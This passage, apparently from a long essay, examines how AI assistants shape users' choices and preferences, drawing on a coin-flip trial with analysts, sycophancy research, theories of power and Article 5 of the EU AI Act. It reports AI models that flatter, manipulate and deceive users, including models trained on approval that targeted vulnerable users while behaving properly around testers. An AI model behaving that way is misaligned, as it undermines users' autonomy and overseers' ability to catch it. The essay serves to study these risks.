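| How to compare them | Change over time in enrolled farms, minus the change in the others | Levels of productivity, adjusted for other differences | 82% |
| Which farms to cover | All members | Only those enrolled | 81% |

Choices like these can settle the recommendation. Suppose a cooperative has nine small farms, where the programme raises productivity by 1%, and one large farm, where it raises productivity by 9%. The large farm produces as much as the other nine together. If all farms count equally, the average gain is

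(9 × 1 + 1 × 9) / 10 = 1.8%,

and the programme fails the board's test. If farms count by how much they produce, the gain is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 9 = 5%, and it passes. Neither calculation is wrong. The choice between them depends partly on whether the cooperative cares more about its typical member or its total output, which is a question of values.

A coin flip decided which option the agent would favour for each analyst and each choice, and the researchers didn't tell the analysts. According to Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*, the agent had to argue for its side without misrepresenting the data, and to give way if the evidence went against it.

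Analysts chose the option the agent favoured 86% of the time, compared with about half the time if the agent had made no difference. On average, then, they chose an option 72 percentage points more often when the agent favoured it than when it favoured the other. Some analysts had stated a preference before the agent made its case. They switched in 60% of cases when the agent argued for the other option and in 6% when it agreed with them.

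The analysts remembered most of their decisions accurately, but when asked to justify them, only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer, while 77% repeated its arguments in at least one, sometimes almost word for word. Of those who filled in a survey afterwards, 52% felt that the final recommendation was more their own than the agent's. The agent had influenced these people about as much as it had influenced those who said it had taken the lead.

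Experience did little to protect people from this influence. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) reports that neither research experience, education, self-rated expertise nor distrust of AI reliably reduced the effect. The Transmitter describes a similar finding from a study of estate agents that did not involve AI. When researchers altered the asking prices on property listings, experienced agents were swayed as much as undergraduates. The students admitted that the price had influenced them, while the agents largely denied it and said they had used their professional judgment.

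### Convinced, or just going along

TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* objects that following a sound argument does not mean giving up your independence. This is a fair point, because the agent offered honest reasons, as persuasion requires. But the analysts heard only one side of each question, and they had no reason to suspect that a coin flip had determined which side. The Saltmere editor who prints only true stories about broken glass influences people in much the same way. The trial is hard to classify under Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's definition of manipulation as hidden influence, because the analysts could see the arguments but not the agent's bias.

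Some analysts may have gone along with the agent without being persuaded. If two methods are equally defensible and the agent has already suggested one, a busy person can reasonably accept it. Herdağdelen and colleagues leave open whether the analysts were persuaded or just went along. If many just went along, the 86% figure measures how often the agent settled the choice but overstates how often it changed someone's mind.

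The agent also took a side on the final recommendation, with much less effect. When it favoured extending the programme, 54% of analysts recommended that, compared with 36% when it favoured ending it. The main analysis also included recommendations for the one-year compromise, and there the researchers estimated the effect at 17 points (p = 0.069). If the agent's stance had no effect, a difference at least that large would occur about 7% of the time. TecnoAndroid adds that the test was one-tailed, so it counted only differences in the expected direction, which makes it easier to reach statistical significance. This is weak evidence that the agent's opinion of the programme affected the recommendations.

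Its earlier advice may have mattered more. The sides that the agents took on the four choices predicted 82% of the recommendations to extend or end the programme, while always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time. This analysis was exploratory, and patterns found afterwards in 50 people often fail to recur. But the result makes sense, because the four choices affected the estimate, which determined whether the programme met the board's threshold. Influence over those choices resembles the control over the agenda that Bachrach and Baratz described.

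The trial tested one model, Claude Opus 4.8, on one task in one profession, and newer Anthropic models had surpassed it by the time the results appeared. The researchers also used instructions to strengthen the agents' preferences so that they could measure the effect. The trial therefore shows what can happen when an agent takes a firm side, and an agent without such instructions might influence people less.

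The study doesn't show that analysts would do better on their own. Another 11 people chose to work without an agent, and six of them made serious errors of method, compared with three of the 50 who used one. They also took longer, with a median of 90 minutes rather than 65. They had less experience on average, so the agent may not account for the whole difference. Still, an analyst who takes an agent's advice may make fewer mistakes but produce slanted work, and is more likely to notice the improvement than the slant.

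### Essays written with a biased assistant

UNN's *AI can influence public opinion even if its bias is known* describes a study in *Science Advances* in which about 2,500 people consulted an AI system while writing about social issues. Researchers from Cornell and other universities had given the system left-wing positions on the death penalty and genetically modified organisms, and right-wing positions on fracking and voting rights for convicts. The writers' own attitudes moved towards the system's position on each issue, including the death penalty, which many people feel strongly about.

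The study tested left-wing and right-wing slants on different issues, so it can't show whether one works better. It does show that people can accept a slant from either side of politics.

The researchers also showed some people similar suggestions as ordinary text, which had less effect. This suggests that the arguments alone don't explain the result, and that people were more affected because they met the suggestions while writing. Someone who accepts a sentence against the death penalty has to write the next one to fit, and may finish the essay with a better case for abolition than she had when she started. This mechanism is a guess, but it would also explain why the analysts repeated their agents' arguments as their own.

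Telling people that the writing assistant was biased, whether before or after they wrote, did not reduce the shift in their attitudes. This conflicts with the experiments on openly persuasive chatbots, where a warning before the conversation helped people to resist. The difference may be that people who expect to hear an argument can prepare to disagree with it. A warning about a writing assistant tells people that some of its suggestions are slanted, but not which ones, or what they would have written without them.

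### Why the effects are so much larger

The agent in the coin-flip trial moved analysts from the 50% expected by chance to 86%, a shift of 36 points. Kalla's eight weeks of covert argument produced a shift of 1 point. A gap this large needs explaining, even though Kalla's study measured survey answers and the coin-flip trial measured choices made at work.

The analysts probably had weak views to begin with. OBOZ.UA reports the researchers' own explanation, that experts often have no position before they start and form one as they work. The trial's figures support this. An analyst who had already stated a preference ended up on the agent's side 60% of the time if it disagreed and 94% if it agreed. The agent's side was random, so these two situations should have been about equally common, which gives an average of

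(60 + 94) / 2 = 77%.

The figure across all choices was 86%, so the agent must have had more success with people who hadn't stated a view. Kalla's chatbot, by contrast, always argued against an opinion the person already held.

People who don't know an answer seem especially open to suggestion. TecnoAndroid describes five experiments by Walter Quattrociocchi, Chiara Marcoccia and Valerio Capraro, in which 3,132 participants could answer hard questions or say they didn't know. When the researchers showed them a deliberately wrong suggestion from an AI system, far fewer admitted they didn't know. Their accuracy fell to about a third of what it was without the suggestion, while their confidence almost doubled. Paying for right answers and charging for wrong ones reduced the effect only slightly.

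The advice also came when people had to decide. An analyst can't finish the report without choosing how to weight the farms, whereas someone who has asked for help with a spreadsheet can ignore a remark about the minimum wage. The analyst also has to defend her choice, which gives her a reason to remember the arguments for it. The analysts had to make a final recommendation too, but the agent's opinion counted for much less there. By then they had an estimate and the board's threshold to compare it with, and people appear to rely less on the assistant when they have some other standard to go by.

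The two studies also differed in what was hidden. Kalla's chatbot had to conceal that it was arguing at all. In the trial, only the coin flip was secret, and the agent could argue openly and at length for its choice of method because that was what the analyst was working on.

No experiment has separated these explanations by varying one at a time, and weak prior views can't be the full explanation if writers also shifted their views on the death penalty. A useful test would repeat the trial with choices on which the analysts' profession has a firm rule. If the analysts still followed the agent most of the time, timing would seem more important than the lack of an opinion.

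### Asking an assistant what to believe

One analysis or essay may have no lasting effect, but Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt (2026) describe how such an effect might last in *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction*. Psychologists call it cognitive offloading when people use something outside the mind, such as a saved list of passwords, to reduce mental work. In belief offloading, people hand over the work of forming, keeping or revising a belief. This differs from storing a password because people reason from their beliefs, act on them and can be asked for their reasons.

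Guingrich and colleagues set three conditions. The person must adopt the belief at least partly because of what the AI system said. She must then reason from it or act on it. The belief must also persist and guide her in other situations. She can meet the first condition while feeling that she made up her own mind, because it requires only that the AI system helped cause the belief, not that she knows it did.

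Their example is a newcomer to Cambridge who asks a chatbot where to buy groceries. It suggests Waitrose, an upmarket supermarket, although her own beliefs might have led her to the cheaper Aldi. She keeps going back, and in time other people come to see her as the sort of person who shops there, and then she does too. The example shows how a trivial suggestion could spread to other parts of someone's life, but the lasting effect is mainly a habit, and it isn't obvious which belief she has handed over.

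The coin-flip trial provides good evidence for the first condition, since only chance decided which side the agent took. The analysts also met the second when they wrote their reports and defended them. To test the third, researchers would have to give the same analysts a new dataset months later, without an agent, and see whether those whose agent had favoured yield per hectare still preferred it. Guingrich and colleagues present a theory rather than data, and they are inconsistent about this last condition. Their definition requires all three, but they also say the first two may be enough. Without the third, the definition would include opinions that last only an afternoon, which differ greatly from the formed wants Lukes wrote about.

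An assistant can also influence people by agreeing with them. The Scholarly Kitchen's *When Your AI Knows You Too Well* (2026) mentions studies in which people asked for advice about a personal conflict. Those who got flattering answers liked the assistant more and were less willing to take responsibility or repair the relationship. This comes closer to changing a want than anything in the trial, because the assistant strengthened a view people already held and so affected whether they still wanted to make up with the other person.

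Longer use may make this worse. The same article describes a study of 38 people's conversations with AI systems over two weeks. The researchers compared five models with and without information about the user. Models often agreed with people more when they had this information. For three of the five, the largest increase came from a short stored profile of the user, though one model showed no significant change. With 38 people, the result is only suggestive, but it is a reason not to apply the 86% to everyday use. The agent in the trial would have opposed an analyst half the time, while an ordinary assistant that knows what she prefers may agree with her.

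### When everyone asks the same assistant

In the trial, coin flips determined which way each analyst was steered, whereas a commercial model with a bias of its own would steer most analysts the same way. Suppose Saltmere and ten other seaside towns each hire an analyst to assess whether a fenced beach is good for residents, and all eleven analysts use the same model. If it tends to count wages and leave out the pleasure of swimming, the towns may get eleven reports that agree. A reader would take this for strong evidence, although most of the agreement came from the shared model. Herdağdelen and colleagues worry about this most in science, public policy and AI safety research, where people count on independent checks. Using different models may not solve the problem, because models from different companies have tended to slant posts and move opinions in similar directions.

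Analysing data won't necessarily correct an AI agent's slant. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers gave AI agents opposing beliefs, then had them analyse data by themselves on questions from political science, public health, psychology and biology. Given the same data and question, the agents reported different and often opposite conclusions. They tried several analyses and tended to select those that fitted the beliefs they had been given. A human supervisor is supposed to catch this, but the coin-flip trial suggests that a supervisor who works alongside the agent will often adopt its choices.

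According to Mediafax, the remedies that Herdağdelen and colleagues propose include having the agent present the case for both options, having it ask for the expert's view before giving its own, and having organizations decide in advance which choices a person must make alone. Turner would instruct his assistant to point out each such choice and explain why a competent analyst might decide differently. Asking for the expert's view first would probably help least, since analysts who had already stated a preference still gave it up 60% of the time when the agent disagreed. Presenting both sides deals more directly with the problem in the trial, where analysts got a good argument for one option and had to think of the argument for the other themselves.

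## Does unintended shaping count as an exercise of power?

The agents in the coin-flip trial favoured one option because researchers had told them to. But a commercial assistant can pick up a slant that nobody chose, and training can teach it to change its users when no one at the company wants that. Whether the company then exercises power over those users depends on what power requires. Some theorists say power requires intention. Others say it requires only that someone could have acted differently, and a third group says it can exist with nobody responsible.

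### How training can change users without a plan

When an assistant is trained on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, nobody specifies how it should earn their approval. It may do so by being right, by agreeing with them, or by changing what they approve of.

Suppose an assistant in Saltmere can be candid or flattering. At first residents approve of 60% of its candid answers and 50% of its flattering ones. After a week of flattery they get used to it and approve of 80% of the flattering answers. If training counts only the first week's approval, candour wins. If it counts average approval over ten weeks, flattery gets

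(50 + 9 × 80) / 10 = 77%,

and candour still gets 60%. The longer training rewards the model for making residents want flattery, though nobody wrote that aim down. Micah Carroll and colleagues found the same incentive in 2022 in simulated recommendation systems, which learned to shift users towards preferences that were easier to satisfy.

Training can also teach a model to look for people who are already easy to influence. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on approval from simulated users, and the models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else. A tester who read 50 random conversations would have a 36% chance (0.98^50) of seeing no vulnerable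 user. Extra safety training and filtering by a second model helped in some settings but made the manipulation subtler in others. Because the users were simulated, the experiment doesn't show how real people would respond.

A few months later something similar happened by accident. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the new version praised poor ideas and encouraged users' doubts, anger and impulsive decisions. The company began withdrawing it three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025), OpenAI said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed this and other changes had weakened the main reward, which had limited flattery. The update had done well in standard tests, and users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but OpenAI, which had no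 specific test for sycophancy before release, went ahead.

The update lasted only days, and nobody measured what users wanted before and after, so the episode is evidence of an accident in training but not that the model changed what users wanted. The pressure behind the update remains, though. People also liked the flattering assistant in the experiments on personal conflicts, so approval ratings would have hidden the harm to their relationships. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, many users protested, and the company soon restored the old model for paying subscribers. The protest doesn't show how many of them, if any, had come to want GPT-4o's manner by using it rather than liking it from the first day.

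As Guingrich and colleagues point out, most chatbot users use one of a few chatbots, so a single update could shift many people's beliefs in the same direction.

### Power as intended effects

The philosopher Bertrand Russell defined power in 1938 as the production of intended effects. The sociologist Dennis Wrong later adapted Russell's definition, describing power as the capacity of some people to produce "intended and foreseen effects" on others.

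In notes for a 2005 MIT course on power, the lecturer defends a definition of this kind with a story about two neighbours whose gardens are separated by a hedge. Whenever A comes out, B goes indoors, but A isn't wearing his glasses and doesn't know B is there. An observer concludes that A can send B inside at any time. If B always goes in when A appears, and otherwise does so a tenth of the time, Dahl's measure of power, M, is 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. The lecturer thinks it silly to credit A with power he doesn't know about, and calls A's effect on B influence instead.

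Requiring intention keeps "power" from covering every way people affect one another, but it also excludes some of their deepest effects. An overprotective mother may change her son's character far more than anyone who sets out to change it. According to MacLean-Lerro and MacLean-Lerro, in *The Social Anatomy and Dynamics of Power*, Wrong's theory counts effects that someone foresaw but didn't aim at. Suppose a company keeps a flattering model because its ratings are good, and knows that some users are growing dependent on it. If the dependence is only a side effect, it would count as an exercise of power under Wrong's definition but not under Russell's. Under either definition, though, a company can avoid being said to exercise power by never finding out what its model does to people.

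### Ignorance that someone could have cured

On Lukes's account, the drug company in his example can't plead ignorance of its medicine's effects, because it could have tested the medicine. Lukes separates this from other kinds of unawareness, such as being unaware of one's own motives or of how other people interpret one's actions. Those raise familiar problems of interpretation. Ignorance of consequences is harder to assess, because we have to judge what people could have discovered at the time.

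The judgment is fairly easy for sycophancy. In 2023 researchers at Anthropic reported that people sometimes preferred a well-written flattering answer to a correct one, and Williams and Carroll published their experiment in 2024. By April 2025 a developer could have known what to test for. Such research therefore changes which effects count as exercises of power on Lukes's account, since an effect that nobody could have foreseen in 2015 may be one that a company ought to have checked for by 2025.

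Lukes took a related distinction, between power and fate, from the sociologist C. Wright Mills. Mills used "fate" for events beyond the control of any group that is compact enough to identify, powerful enough to decide, and able to foresee the consequences. The few companies that train leading models meet the first two conditions, and better tests would help them foresee the consequences. The model itself holds no power on this account, as Lukes maintained in the preface that Circus Bazaar published.

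### Hayward and Lukes on structure

In John Steinbeck's *The Grapes of Wrath*, a tenant farmer threatens to shoot the tractor driver who is about to knock down his house. The driver says that he would lose his job if he refused, that his orders came from the bank, and that the bank gets its orders from the East. He says there may be nobody to shoot. In *Nobody to Shoot?*, Hayward and Lukes (2008) use the scene to end a debate about cases where people plainly constrain others' lives but no one seems responsible.

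They agree that power need not be intentional. Their main example is housing in older American cities, where poor and black residents struggle to find decent homes. Lukes says that a landlord who turns away black tenants has power over them, and so does an official who could change the zoning rules and doesn't. He thinks a family that moves to the suburbs for lower taxes and better services does not have power over them, although many such moves together erode the city's tax base. He calls the result structural to the extent that nobody could have controlled it.

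Clarissa Hayward thinks this leaves out too much. She draws on the French philosopher Michel Foucault, who argued that power forms people, including those who benefit from it, through the norms and identities they live by. Laws, rules and norms limit what everyone can do and be. People made these limits and can change them, so Hayward thinks scholars of power should study and criticize them whether or not they can identify who is responsible. She is concerned with limits that are significant and unequal and that can be remedied.

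One of her examples is about where wants come from. From the New Deal until the early 1960s, the Federal Housing Administration insured mortgages on close to a third of new American housing, and less than 2% of those mortgages went to African Americans. The agency favoured loans in segregated neighbourhoods, and white families who bought homes there acquired an interest in property values that depended partly on keeping the neighbourhood white. By 2008 no federal agency discriminated in this way and the officials who had helped to create the interest were long gone, but owners who were simply protecting their investments kept the pattern of segregation going.

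Lukes answered that people who can remedy such a constraint are responsible for it, and therefore powerful, even if they didn't cause it. He worried that talk of structures helps powerful people to blame "the system". After Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005, Donald Rumsfeld, the defence secretary, said that under the Constitution state and local officials were the first responders. Warren Evans, a sheriff in Michigan, faced a similar constraint when his governor asked him to wait for a formal request before sending supplies and a rescue team, but he ignored her. For Lukes, the contrast shows that the line between structure and power is disputed, and that some people have an interest in where it is drawn.

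Hayward, by contrast, warned that if only people who are to blame for an injustice have power, everyone else who helps to produce it can say that they did nothing wrong and have nothing to answer for. She follows the philosopher Iris Young in separating blame from political responsibility, a duty to work with others to change the processes one takes part in.

Lukes's answer brings him close to Hayward, because someone, if only a legislature, can usually do something about a remediable constraint. Their remaining disagreement is partly about words. Keith Dowding's *Agency and structure* (2008) concludes that both descriptions can be true of the same events, and that the choice between them reflects whom the speaker wants to hold responsible. Guzzini (1993), writing about international relations, proposed keeping "power" for agents and using "governance" for effects that no particular agent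 produces. That would be tidier, but Hayward's complaint depends on calling those effects power.

The GPT-4o update fits both accounts. Like the families who moved to the suburbs, users did nothing wrong when they rewarded a pleasant answer, and their combined ratings helped to produce a model that flattered users. But one company collected the ratings and decided how much they should count, so on Lukes's account there is an agent to hold responsible. In *On power and responsibility*, Hayward (2006) holds that power relations are more legitimate the more the people affected by them can reshape them. ChatGPT's users could rate an answer, but they had no say in whether the company should train a model on the ratings.

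### Power that nobody uses

All of these accounts start from an effect. Republican philosophers, who take their name from the Roman republic, think power can wrong people before it has had any effect. They start from the example of a Roman slave, who depends on his master's goodwill even if the master never interferes.

In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) gives the modern example of an employer who could fire a worker for speaking out about the government. At election time the employer lets her say what she likes, but she is still speaking by permission. Pettit holds that anyone who can interfere in her choice more or less at will dominates her in that choice, whether or not they interfere. The domination is clearly objectionable when it affects basic liberties, such as communicating or managing one's own affairs. Pettit's test of whether people are secure enough is whether they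 can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference.

The owner of a popular chatbot can change its hidden instructions overnight. If the owner could use this to mislead people about choices that matter, and neither law nor public pressure prevents it, then on Pettit's account the owner dominates those people even while every answer is fair. This suggests a different remedy from the other theories, because evidence that the chatbot is currently unbiased wouldn't be enough. Users would also need some check on what the owner can do with it.

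Pettit holds that a dominator must know about their power, because someone who doesn't know that they could interfere is, strictly speaking, unable to interfere. He also counts as interference only what an agent does knowingly, so a slant that a company never noticed would not qualify.

His list of ways to interfere has a gap at the most ambitious part of Lukes's theory, the shaping of what people want. The list includes removing an option, replacing it, misrepresenting it, and threatening to do any of these. Someone who deceives Ana about the sea misrepresents her options. But if an assistant told her nothing false, left the beach open and gradually led her to stop caring for it, no item on the list would clearly apply.

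The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018, revised 2025) describes another worry, that domination might become so common that nobody could sensibly complain about it. For example, any class of students could drive out its professor if they all chose to. Republicans reply that a group must be organized, or ready to act together, before it can dominate anyone. A company plainly meets that condition. The same article discusses warehouses where algorithms assign the work and cut the hours of slow workers, who usually cannot contest the decision. Some theorists see domination there without a human master, but the standard republican answer is that agents dominate through such systems, which would make the company that installed the algorithm the master.

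### Four designers

Suppose a firm gives Saltmere a free assistant, and residents who use it gradually lose interest in the beach, to their cost. The firm's designer may have

- intended this, and written instructions to run the beach down;
- trained the assistant on approval, noticed the effect and left it because the ratings were good;
- never looked, although comparing users with non-users would have revealed it;
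- had no way to discover it with any method known at the time.

| Account | Intended it | Knew and left it | Could have known | Could not have known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russell | Power | No power if only a side effect | No power | No power |
| Wrong | Power | Power | No power | No power |
| Lukes | Power | Power | Power | No power |
| Hayward | Power | Power | Power | Power, if the effect is significant, unequal and remediable |
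| Pettit | Domination | Domination | Domination only through what the firm knows it could do | The same |

Pettit's entries assume that the firm can mislead residents about important choices and nothing stops it. In the last two columns, he would object to the firm's unused power to mislead, not to the residents' loss of interest, which the firm didn't knowingly cause.

The accounts differ most over a firm that never checked whether its system shapes what users want. If power requires intention or foresight, the firm has only influenced its users, and finding out more would expose it to the charge of exercising power over them. Lukes's account instead gives the firm a reason to check. OpenAI's conduct in April 2025 falls between this case and the previous one. The company didn't want its model to flatter users, and none of its measurements showed that it did, but its own testers had sensed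 a problem.

Blame seems out of place for a designer who could not have known about the effect. A firm that profits from an effect it couldn't discover looks lucky rather than powerful, and the political theorist Brian Barry argued that getting what you want without intervening doesn't show that you have power. Abizadeh (2025), in *Elicitory Structural Power and Agential Power*, argues, by contrast, that agents can have power through their place in a structure and not only through what they intentionally do. The residents have lost something on either view. Once someone discovers the effect, the firm can no longer plead ignorance, and if it leaves the assistant unchanged, it exercises power from then on by Lukes's account. Hayward's account matters most before the discovery, because it gives people a reason to investigate an unequal pattern even when they don't suspect anyone of causing it.

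### Article 5 of the EU AI Act

Courts face the same choice. Hayward notes that the US Supreme Court once accepted a pattern of discriminatory effects as grounds for a remedy and later required proof of intent. The EU's AI Act uses both standards. Article 5, which lists banned practices and has applied since February 2025, covers an AI system when all of these conditions hold:

1. It uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
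2. These have "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
3. They lead someone to take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
4. The result causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

The third condition is close to Dahl's definition of power. A separate ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation. Again, the system must have "the objective, or the effect" of distorting their behaviour, and there is a threshold of significant harm. This ban would not necessarily protect the kind of user that Williams and Carroll's models learned to target, because being easily led is not one of the listed vulnerabilities.

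The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 interpret the word "purposefully", which seems to require intention, to cover techniques that are designed to undermine people's free choice or that objectively aim to. They also accept that a system may manipulate people without any human intending it. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say on how to interpret the Act. The Act's preamble says that a provider need not have intended the harm. It adds that it may not be possible to assume an intention to distort behaviour when the cause lies outside the system and the provider's control, and the provider could not reasonably have foreseen it. Lukes drew nearly the same distinction between the drug company and the early cigarette makers.

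Article 5 could therefore apply to the designer who intended the slant, the one who left it in place and perhaps the one who never checked for it, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. In practice, the other conditions exclude many cases. The guidelines distinguish manipulation from lawful persuasion, which is open about its aims and respects people's autonomy. A regulator would also have to show what users would have decided without the system, and usually only the company has the comparison groups needed to do so. Flattery might meet the threshold of harm if it led someone to stop taking essential medicine, but probably not if it only prolonged a quarrel.

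The harms covered by the preamble can build up over time and are mainly to health and finances. If the Saltmere assistant leaves Ana healthy and solvent but no longer interested in the sea, Article 5 probably doesn't apply, even if the designer planned her loss of interest.

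## How could anyone tell a shaped preference from an authentic one?

Ana's indifference to the sea has a cause, but so did her love of it. Perhaps her grandfather took her swimming every summer and praised her for staying in when it was cold. If outside causes made a preference inauthentic, nobody would have an authentic one. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews research in which people form their preferences as they choose, use tools and even answer survey questions, rather than looking them up in an inner list.

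A preference is authentic if it counts as the person's own under some stated test. For the test to be useful, whoever proposes it has to specify which causes disqualify a preference and explain why an AI assistant's influence might disqualify one when a grandfather's doesn't.

### Standing by a desire

In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt proposed a test based on people's desires about their own desires. Two addicts may crave the same drug, but one hates the craving and wishes he could resist it, while the other is glad to have it. Frankfurt thought the first addict's craving moves him against his will, whereas the second has made the craving his own.

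This test works well when people wish they wanted something else. Suppose Ana keeps booking the pool, is annoyed with herself for it and wishes she still wanted to swim in the sea. Her taste for the pool fails the test, and nobody has to reconstruct her past to see that.

The wife whom Mill described is a harder case. Her upbringing taught her to submit and also to approve of her wish to submit, so her wish passes Frankfurt's test. Frankfurt accepted this kind of result, and wrote in 1975 that it doesn't matter how someone came to identify with a desire. But Lukes was interested in exactly this kind of case, where power shapes both a want and the person's approval of it. By Frankfurt's test, the resulting preference is authentic, though it would not be if power had shaped only the want.

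### Accepting how it arose

John Christman replied in *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991) that the history of a desire does matter. On his account, a desire is autonomous only if the person did not resist its development, or would not have resisted if she had paid attention to it. Her lack of resistance must not result from something that inhibits reflection, and she must be able to reflect on it with minimal rationality and without deceiving herself.

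Suppose Ana learns that the hotel's app tried out different cards on people like her until it found one they gave in to. She may well say she would have resisted if she had known, but she is probably grateful when she thinks about her grandfather's praise. Christman's test therefore distinguishes the app's influence from the grandfather's without making all outside influence suspect.

This test can reject authentic desires too, though. A man whose father threw him into the harbour until he learned to swim resisted at the time, but he may have loved swimming for the forty years since. Christman's later version, in *The Politics of Persons* (2009), handles this case better. Its test is whether people would feel alienated from a desire when they reflect on how it arose, and this man wouldn't.

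The test can also count a shaped preference as authentic, because the wife in Mill's example may think her strict upbringing was right. Christman can answer that an upbringing like hers inhibits reflection, but someone then has to show that it inhibited her reflection, without using her failure to rebel as evidence.

### Learning that power produced it

A third test comes from critical theory, a tradition of German social thought that tries to free people from beliefs that keep them oppressed. In *The Idea of a Critical Theory* (1981), Raymond Geuss reconstructed its central claim, that people hold some beliefs only because they don't know how they acquired them. Bernard Williams turned this into a test in *Truth and Truthfulness* (2002). It applies when members of a disadvantaged group believe a story that justifies someone else's power over them. The test is whether they would give up the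 story if they properly understood how they came to believe it.

Ruth, the hotel cleaner, thinks the beach is dirty because she has read it in the newspaper for twenty years. When she learns that the hotel company funded the newspaper, she loses her reason for trusting it. The test relies on her own standards of evidence, so nobody has to tell her what to conclude.

Learning where a belief came from doesn't show that it is false. Children learn multiplication from adults who can punish them, but if they thought about this, they would rightly keep believing what they were taught, because they can check it. The test allows for that. It works less well for someone whose church has taught her that its authority comes from God, because she will take the church's role in producing her beliefs as a reason to keep them.

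The test also works better for beliefs than for wants. Learning where a belief came from can undermine the evidence for it, but if Ana now finds the sea unpleasantly cold, she will still find it cold after learning why. She may disown her preference for the pool and still have it, like Frankfurt's unwilling addict.

An experiment described earlier came close to this test. People who had written about social issues with a biased assistant learned of its bias afterwards, and their attitudes stayed where the assistant had moved them. On a literal reading of the test, their new attitudes were not a product of ignorance. But Williams asked about people who properly understand what happened, and these participants may have believed that the assistant was biased without believing that it had influenced them.

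### Hearing the other side

In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill wrote that someone who knows only their own side of a case knows little even of that. This suggests testing whether a preference survives serious exposure to competing views. Chen and Yang ran such a test with students in Beijing, whose opinions changed once they read blocked news sites.

A preference can survive exposure to alternatives and still have been shaped, so its survival is weaker evidence than a change would be. Many Amish communities give teenagers some freedom before they decide whether to be baptized, and most choose baptism. By then they have seen something of the outside world, but they were raised to distrust it and their schooling usually ended at about fourteen. Leaving would also separate them from most of the people they know.

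An authentic preference can also give way under argument. In the experiments against champion debaters, nearly half of the people who had opposed the AI's side ended up supporting it. It would be odd to conclude that they had held no view of their own, when they had met more claims than they could answer. A fair test would have to balance the two sides, and whoever decides what counts as balance gains some influence over the result, as the organizers of a deliberative poll do.

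### When power has also shaped the judge

All of these tests rely on the person's own judgment, since she has to endorse a desire, accept its history, or decide whether to keep it after learning something new. But her judgment has causes too. If an assistant taught Ana to value convenience above everything, she will approve of her taste for the pool by that standard. She could examine the standard, but she would need another one to do so, and the assistant may have shaped that too.

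Gary Watson raised a version of this problem in 1975, when he asked why a desire about a desire should have more authority than any other desire. Frankfurt's best answer, in *Identification and Wholeheartedness* (1987), compares reflection to checking a sum. It isn't arbitrary to stop once you have checked the sum and see no reason to expect a different answer. This is right about sums, but a person raised never to doubt will also stop reflecting, and much sooner.

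No test can end the regress by finding a judge whom nothing has shaped, but a test can require the judge's standard to come from somewhere other than the influence being examined. Ana could read her diary from before she had the assistant, or talk to members of the swimming club who have never used it. Those standards were shaped too, but not by the assistant. This doesn't establish that a preference is authentic, but it lets researchers study how much a particular influence changed it.

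### How much the coin flips explain

The coin-flip trial is well suited to this, because only chance decided which side an analyst's agent took. Analysts chose the agent's option in 86 of every 100 choices. If their agents had taken no side, they would have matched the coin about 50 times, whatever their own tastes were, because a coin is equally likely to land on either option. The agents' advocacy therefore added 86 − 50 = 36 matches. Assuming that it put nobody off, the share of agreeing choices that differ from what an agent without a side would have produced is

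36 / 86 = 42%.

The answer is different if the alternative is an agent on the opposite side. That agent would also have won 86 choices in 100 and left 14 for the first option. So 86 − 14 = 72 choices go whichever way the agent goes, and the share of agreeing choices that would have been different is

72 / 86 = 84%.

The second figure is double the first because, in half of the 72 choices, the coin landed on the option that the analyst would have picked with a neutral agent. The agent didn't change those choices, but an agent favoring the other option would have.

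If some analysts resisted being told what to do, both figures are too low. Suppose that in 4 choices out of 100 the analyst would go against the agent whichever side it took. For agreement to remain at 86%, analysts must follow the agent in 76 choices rather than 72, and the shares rise to 44% and 88%.

The same calculation works for each of the four choices if we use the agreement rates that OBOZ.UA gives and assume the coins came out about even.

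| Choice | Agreed with the agent | Would differ with a neutral agent | Would differ with an opposed agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| What to measure | 92% | 46% | 91% |
| How to weight the farms | 90% | 44% | 89% |
| How to compare them | 82% | 39% | 78% |
| Which farms to cover | 81% | 38% | 77% |

Which baseline to use depends on the question. An analyst who wants to know whether a fair assistant would have led her to a different choice needs the 42% figure, while a cooperative that wants to know how much the agent's maker could decide for it needs the 84% figure. On Dahl's measure, the agent's power M over a choice is 0.86 − 0.50 = 0.36 in the first case and 0.86 − 0.14 = 0.72 in the second.

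A third baseline would be working without an agent, but the trial can't provide it because the analysts who worked alone had chosen to do so.

These figures describe groups of choices and don't identify which people the agent influenced. Suppose an analyst's complaint could succeed only if the agent had more likely than not changed her choice. The probability is 42% when the agent is compared with a neutral one, so she would lose, and 84% when it is compared with an opposed one, so she would win, even though she and her report are the same in both cases.

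Analysts who had stated a preference beforehand provide a better clue, because there is a record of what they wanted. Of these, 60% switched when the agent disagreed with them, compared with 6% when it agreed. This suggests that about 90% of those who switched when it disagreed (54 of every 60) would have kept their choice if it had agreed. The share who would have kept their choice with a neutral agent may be lower, because an agent that agrees may keep people from changing their minds on their own.

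Turner concludes from the trial that asking people how much they relied on AI gives an incomplete picture of its influence. People's work might reveal more about that influence than their answers do. Herdağdelen and colleagues tested whether an agent's opinion led analysts to recommend a policy that conflicted with their own estimate, and found that the rate of such recommendations rose by 23 percentage points. But with so few analysts, the result was not statistically significant (p = 0.110), and people can have good reasons for going against an estimate.

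### Comparing with natural change

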